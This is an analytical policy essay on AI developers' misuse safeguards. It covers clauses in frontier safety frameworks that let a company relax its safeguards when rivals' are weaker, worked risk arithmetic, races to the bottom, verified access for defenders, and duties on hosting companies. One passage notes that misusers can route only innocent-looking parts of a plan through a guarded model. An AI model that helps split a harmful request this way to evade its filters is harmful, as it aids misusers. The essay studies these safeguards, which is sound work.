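A limit on total risk needs a fixed reference point, such as the risk in 2023 or a maximum expected number of deaths per year. If the reference point changes with every release, so does the limit. *CENTRY* proposes a "risk budget" that caps how much each component of an AI system may contribute. That budget covers only one system, but a limit on total risk would also have to cover every other developer's models.

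The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to maintain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. These are good reasons not to make one company responsible for limiting total risk, but they do not make a moving baseline any better at limiting it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

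A model's marginal risk can be low even when the total risk exceeds an acceptable limit. Suppose a government decides that no more than 30 of the 1,000 attempts in the first table may succeed. The new model adds only two successes to the competitor's 98, so withholding it would achieve very little, but the total is already more than three times the limit. Even if every closed model had a perfect safeguard, the open-weight models would still allow 40 successes. The government would have to get the remaining reduction from other measures, such as better defences or controls on materials.

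## Should a developer weaken its safeguards because substitutes exist?

Several developers' safety frameworks let them relax their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company will then require. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counted thirteen organisations with a published framework. At least six of the frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

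### Four versions of the clause

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a capability if another developer releases a model that has that capability at a "High" or "Critical" level, OpenAI's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause.

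If the rival has released an open-weight model whose refusals users can remove, OpenAI can easily stay more protective, because almost any filter on a closed model protects better than removable refusals. The only demanding condition is then the one about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it loosened its restrictions, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press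 the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but it still argues in the new version that some measures reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The new version also allows weaker security against theft of a model's weights if the model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, but this provision does not cover what users may ask.

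Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two equally capable models are available, neither can reach the threshold, because a misuser could use either one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### Where the clauses stand now

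Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. These plans include its existing protections against people who want help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it will keep filters at least as robust as its first ones, continue to test them, and give trusted users exemptions.

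The recommendations are more demanding. For the same threat, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that its model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but won't promise to do so unilaterally. In an appendix, the company commits to following the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

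Anthropic's old clause let it do less if a rival was careless, and the new one requires it to do more if its rivals are careful. The result may be the same for the most expensive measures, because Anthropic can still fall short on them if no other developer adopts them. But its basic misuse filters no longer depend on what rivals do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that assess both overall and marginal risk, so outsiders can at least compare the two.

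OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's existing thresholds to classify the company's new model. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The April 2025 clause therefore still seems to be in force, but OpenAI has not said whether the rewrite will keep it.

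OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European law, has no such clause. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. To decide whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 can't make that help look smaller. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and a rival's behaviour could influence that decision.

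The Google DeepMind and Meta texts described here date from 2025, and either company may have revised its policy since.

No developer is publicly known to have weakened a safeguard under one of these clauses. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't made one. Meta's silence is weaker evidence, because its test is part of how it classifies a model and does not require an announcement. OpenAI's publicly reported changes in 2026 tightened its safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes stricter monitoring and isolation of OpenAI's models, although these measures mostly restrict the models rather than their users.

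Anthropic came closest to acting on the argument. It gave up its unilateral promise partly because a careful developer might pause while others went ahead without strong protections. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its commitments in advance and did not invoke the old clause.

### The European code

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help them comply with the EU AI Act. According to METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the Code's measures for reducing risk are in Commitments 5 and 6. Commitment 5 covers safety measures, including most safeguards against misuse, and Commitment 6 covers security measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

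According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 appears to let a developer assess security risks relative to open models. They found it less clear whether Commitment 5 allows the same for safety risks.

There is good reason to treat weight security and misuse filters differently when an equally capable open-weight model exists. A thief gains little by stealing weights that are no better than ones anyone can download. But a closed model with weak filters can still help someone who could not run the open-weight model, so the filters remain useful. The permission under Commitment 6 also seems to cover only comparisons with open models, so it would not help a company whose competitor has a poorly guarded closed model.

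### The case for adjusting

As substitutes improve, a safeguard prevents less harm but still blocks just as many legitimate users. Security staff and researchers ask some of the same questions as attackers, and commercial models refused requests from Hugging Face's investigators during an emergency.

Suppose misusers would cause 100 units of harm a year with an unguarded model. A safeguard blocks 90% of their attempts, but its mistaken refusals do the equivalent of 20 units of harm to defenders and researchers. If D is the displacement ratio, the share of blocked harm that misusers cause anyway by other means, the safeguard prevents 90 × (1 − D) units. That exceeds 20 only while D is below about 0.78. If a better open-weight model raises D to 0.9, the safeguard prevents 9 units of harm and causes 20, so keeping it unchanged would do more harm than good.

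This argument is sound if the numbers are right. It is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well and that many defenders need, such as analysing malicious software. It is weaker for biological weapons, where far fewer people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous help and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is stronger against a unilateral pause than against a filter, because a pause can make a company lose its place among the leaders, while a filter uses some computing power and annoys some customers. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, which partly offsets these drawbacks.

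### When would the total risk stay the same?

A developer that relies on such a clause has to believe that weaker safeguards won't meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for this to hold when a developer lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival:

- misusers know about the rival's model
- they can switch to it with little trouble
- they gain nothing from using both models together

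They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Suppose 1,000 misusers a year each have a 10% chance of succeeding with either of two models if they aren't blocked. One model has no safeguards, but only 400 of the misusers know about it. All 1,000 know about the other, which blocks 90% of attempts, and the people it blocks give up if they know of no alternative. The 400 who know about the unguarded model achieve 40 successes, and the other 600 achieve 6. If the developer of the better-known model removes its safeguard, the total rises from 46 to 100, even though an equally capable unguarded model was already available.

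A defender of the clause could reply that people who have never heard of the alternatives are unlikely to be dangerous. If those 600 would succeed only 1% of the time, dropping the safeguard raises the total number of successful attacks from about 41 to 46. That is a much smaller increase, but 13% more attacks would still be a lot if each could kill thousands of people. Weakening a safeguard could also attract misusers, since those who read OpenAI's promised announcement would learn that two models had become easier to misuse.

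The second condition is more plausible when the rival's model is also a hosted service, because switching may take no more than a new account, whereas moving to a large open-weight model takes hardware and skill. This obstacle will probably shrink as hosting gets easier. That is a reason to weaken the safeguard later, if at all, because a developer can loosen a closed model's filter at any time but can't undo the harm from loosening it too early.

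The third condition can fail badly when models have different strengths. In a two-step plan, one model might get the first step right 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time, while a rival's model gets the first right 40% of the time and the second 90%. A misuser with either model alone completes the plan 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), so the models look equally dangerous. A misuser who can use both completes it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If the first developer dropped its safeguard because an equally capable unguarded model existed, it would more than double the misuser's chance of completing the plan.

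The gain is smaller if both models are good at the same things, which may be true of models trained in similar ways. A misuser can also combine models while the safeguard is in place by sending the guarded model only the parts of his plan that look innocent. The safeguard then prevents only the combinations in which the guarded model would have done something recognisably harmful.

Even if all three conditions hold for experts, the safeguard may be worth keeping because it can still stop less skilled misusers. In the earlier example with two groups, casual misusers would have caused 40% of the harm and had a D of 0.08. If open-weight models improved until D reached 1 for the skilled group, the safeguard would remove none of that group's risk. But if it still blocked 90% of casual attempts, it would remove 0.9 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.08), or about 33%, of the total risk.

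Casual misusers may rarely manage anything serious. If they accounted for only 5% of the harm, the safeguard would remove about 4% of the risk, and the burden on defenders might well outweigh that benefit. Yet some companies' own thresholds concern people with limited skills. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's second tier covers novices. If a company requires a safeguard because of what a novice could do, an expert's ability to switch to another model is a weak reason to remove it.

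These conditions apply to deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that accidental harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people exposed. A developer that loosens a general filter because misusers have alternatives could increase those harms even if misuse stayed the same.

### Judging a rival's model

To use OpenAI's clause or Anthropic's former one, a company has to establish that a rival's model is dangerous enough and that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. If the company overestimates the model's danger or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it lowers its own protection without good reason.

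Developers have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. A rival's published test results may be incomplete or flattering. The rival's safeguards may be even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and an outsider who sends the model a few requests won't see them all. Competitive pressure also gives a company a reason to believe its rival is careless.

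Outside testing partly answers this objection. Anyone with the hardware can examine an open-weight model, government institutes test closed ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models. A company that rigorously confirmed the facts, as OpenAI's clause requires, would make fewer mistakes. But Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would do the assessment. In November 2026, OpenAI said it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It is hard to see how a company in that position could rigorously confirm that a rival's closed model has weaker safeguards.

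One company's mistake can also lead others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has weakened its safeguards. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Once that company has lowered its own safeguards, the other four can correctly conclude that a rival has weaker protection and lower theirs in response.

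### Why safeguards are worth more when others have them

Most safeguards against misuse remove some risk even when other companies lack them, because some blocked people give up or have to use something that works less well. Google DeepMind's claim that some measures work only if everyone adopts them is therefore too strong for most of these safeguards, though each one does remove more risk when other companies have safeguards too.

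Suppose companies A, B and C offer equally capable models, and any safeguard they use blocks every misuse attempt. A misuser succeeds 10% of the time with an unguarded model from any of these companies and 4% of the time with an open-weight model. He tries A first. If A blocks him, he is equally likely to try B or use the open-weight model. If B blocks him, he is equally likely to try C or use the open-weight model. If C blocks him too, he uses the open-weight model.

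| Other companies with a safeguard | Success rate if A has none | Success rate if A has one | Removed by A's safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 7% | 3 points |
| B | 10% | 5.5% | 4.5 points |
| B and C | 10% | 4% | 6 points |

Developer A's safeguard removes twice as much risk when developers B and C also have safeguards as when only A does, because a misuser blocked by A has fewer good alternatives.

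This is also how a race to the bottom could start. Suppose A will keep its safeguard only if it removes at least 5 points. It does so while B and C have safeguards, but if C drops its own, A's removes only 4.5 points and A drops it too. B's safeguard then has less effect, since people blocked by B can go to A or C. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could set the standard for the whole industry in this way.

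A developer that weakens its safeguards isn't necessarily reckless. When a model falls below Meta's critical threshold, Meta weighs the benefits of releasing it as well as the risks, and may reasonably decide that an open release with weaker safeguards does more good than harm. Other companies that compare their own risk with Meta's models could then cite that release to justify loosening their safeguards.

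OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is meant to prevent this race. If every company kept such a promise, none would weaken its safeguards to the level of the least careful one. But the least careful company would still determine how far the others could weaken theirs, and it may have made no promise. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's former one includes a rule for restoring safeguards if the rival later improves, so a temporary lapse by one company could lower the standard for years.

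Legal liability might discourage companies from using the clauses. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that recognises a risk, installs a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. A company that never had the safeguard might be in a better legal position, even though it took less care.

### Verified access for defenders

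A developer can reduce a safeguard's burden on legitimate users without weakening it for everybody. Anthropic does this by exempting trusted users, and OpenAI does it through its trusted access programme, which Hugging Face joined after the attack. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan describes the aim as "controlled acceleration", which means getting advanced capabilities to trusted defenders quickly while keeping safeguards and monitoring.

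In the example where mistaken refusals do 20 units of harm, suppose verified access removed three quarters of that harm. The safeguard would then be worth keeping until D reached about 0.94, instead of 0.78. A developer that hasn't tried verified access can't claim that its safeguard does more harm than it prevents, because verified access might avoid much of that harm.

Large companies can pass verification more easily than independent researchers or the staff of a small hospital, especially in countries the developer doesn't serve. Misusers may pose as defenders or buy a verified account. Defenders also need to be verified before an emergency, since an investigator who is refused during an attack can't wait days for approval. Even so, a developer can suspend a verified account when it finds abuse, while weakening the filter for everyone helps every misuser.

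### Common standards

If all leading developers adopt the same safeguards at once, none of them loses customers to a less careful rival, and each safeguard removes more risk. Anthropic thinks the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Similarly, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and reporting of incidents under compatible national and international standards, and its *People must remain in control of the future*, from November, offers a starting point for shared safety standards.

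A standard is less useful when compliance is hard to check. OpenAI proposes to base its capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, and that the company's chief scientist concedes such values are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Difficulty in checking also weakens Anthropic's conditional commitments, because they take effect only when the company can be confident about what its rivals are doing.

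Common standards among closed developers also don't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. In the three-company example, full agreement lowers the misuser's chance only from 10% to 4%. The remaining 4% depends on the open-weight model, and measures aimed at hosting companies or training data could affect that model.

### Duties on hosting companies

Governments could require companies that rent out computing power or host open-weight models to check who their customers are, keep records and act on signs of serious misuse. The largest open-weight models need hardware that most people don't own, so regulating these companies could still limit misuse after the weights are public.

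In the first example of the risk formula, blocked misusers who moved to an open-weight model accounted for 0.20 of a D of 0.28. If duties on hosts made half of those misusers give up, D would fall to 0.18, and a safeguard that blocks 90% of attempts would remove 74% of the risk instead of 65%, without any change by the closed model's developer.

The people who gave up would probably be the less skilled half, so the real improvement would be smaller. A state-backed group with its own machines doesn't need a host, and anyone can run a small model at home. Misusers could also rent from a host in another country. Strict hosts could refuse defenders too. Unlike Hugging Face, a security team that depends on a hosting company would have no open-weight model to fall back on if the host filtered as heavily as the closed developers do, so hosts would also need some form of verified access.

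### Removing hazardous training data

A developer can also make an open-weight model less useful to misusers by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. This need not do much harm to legitimate uses, as UK AISI found with protein models. However, further training may restore what the developer left out.

If a developer removes dangerous data from a model's training set, a misuser needs that data, computing power and some skill to restore the lost capability, so the measure should work best against people who lack them. It probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can identify and remove data on dangerous viruses, whereas the ability to find software flaws draws on ordinary programming knowledge that a useful model needs.

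The measure comes too late for models that are already public, and it helps only if the developers of the strongest new open-weight models all adopt it, because misusers can download any model whose developer doesn't. A company that sells access to a closed model has little influence over this unless it also releases open-weight models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A company that does both can at least make its own open-weight models less useful to the people its filters turn away.
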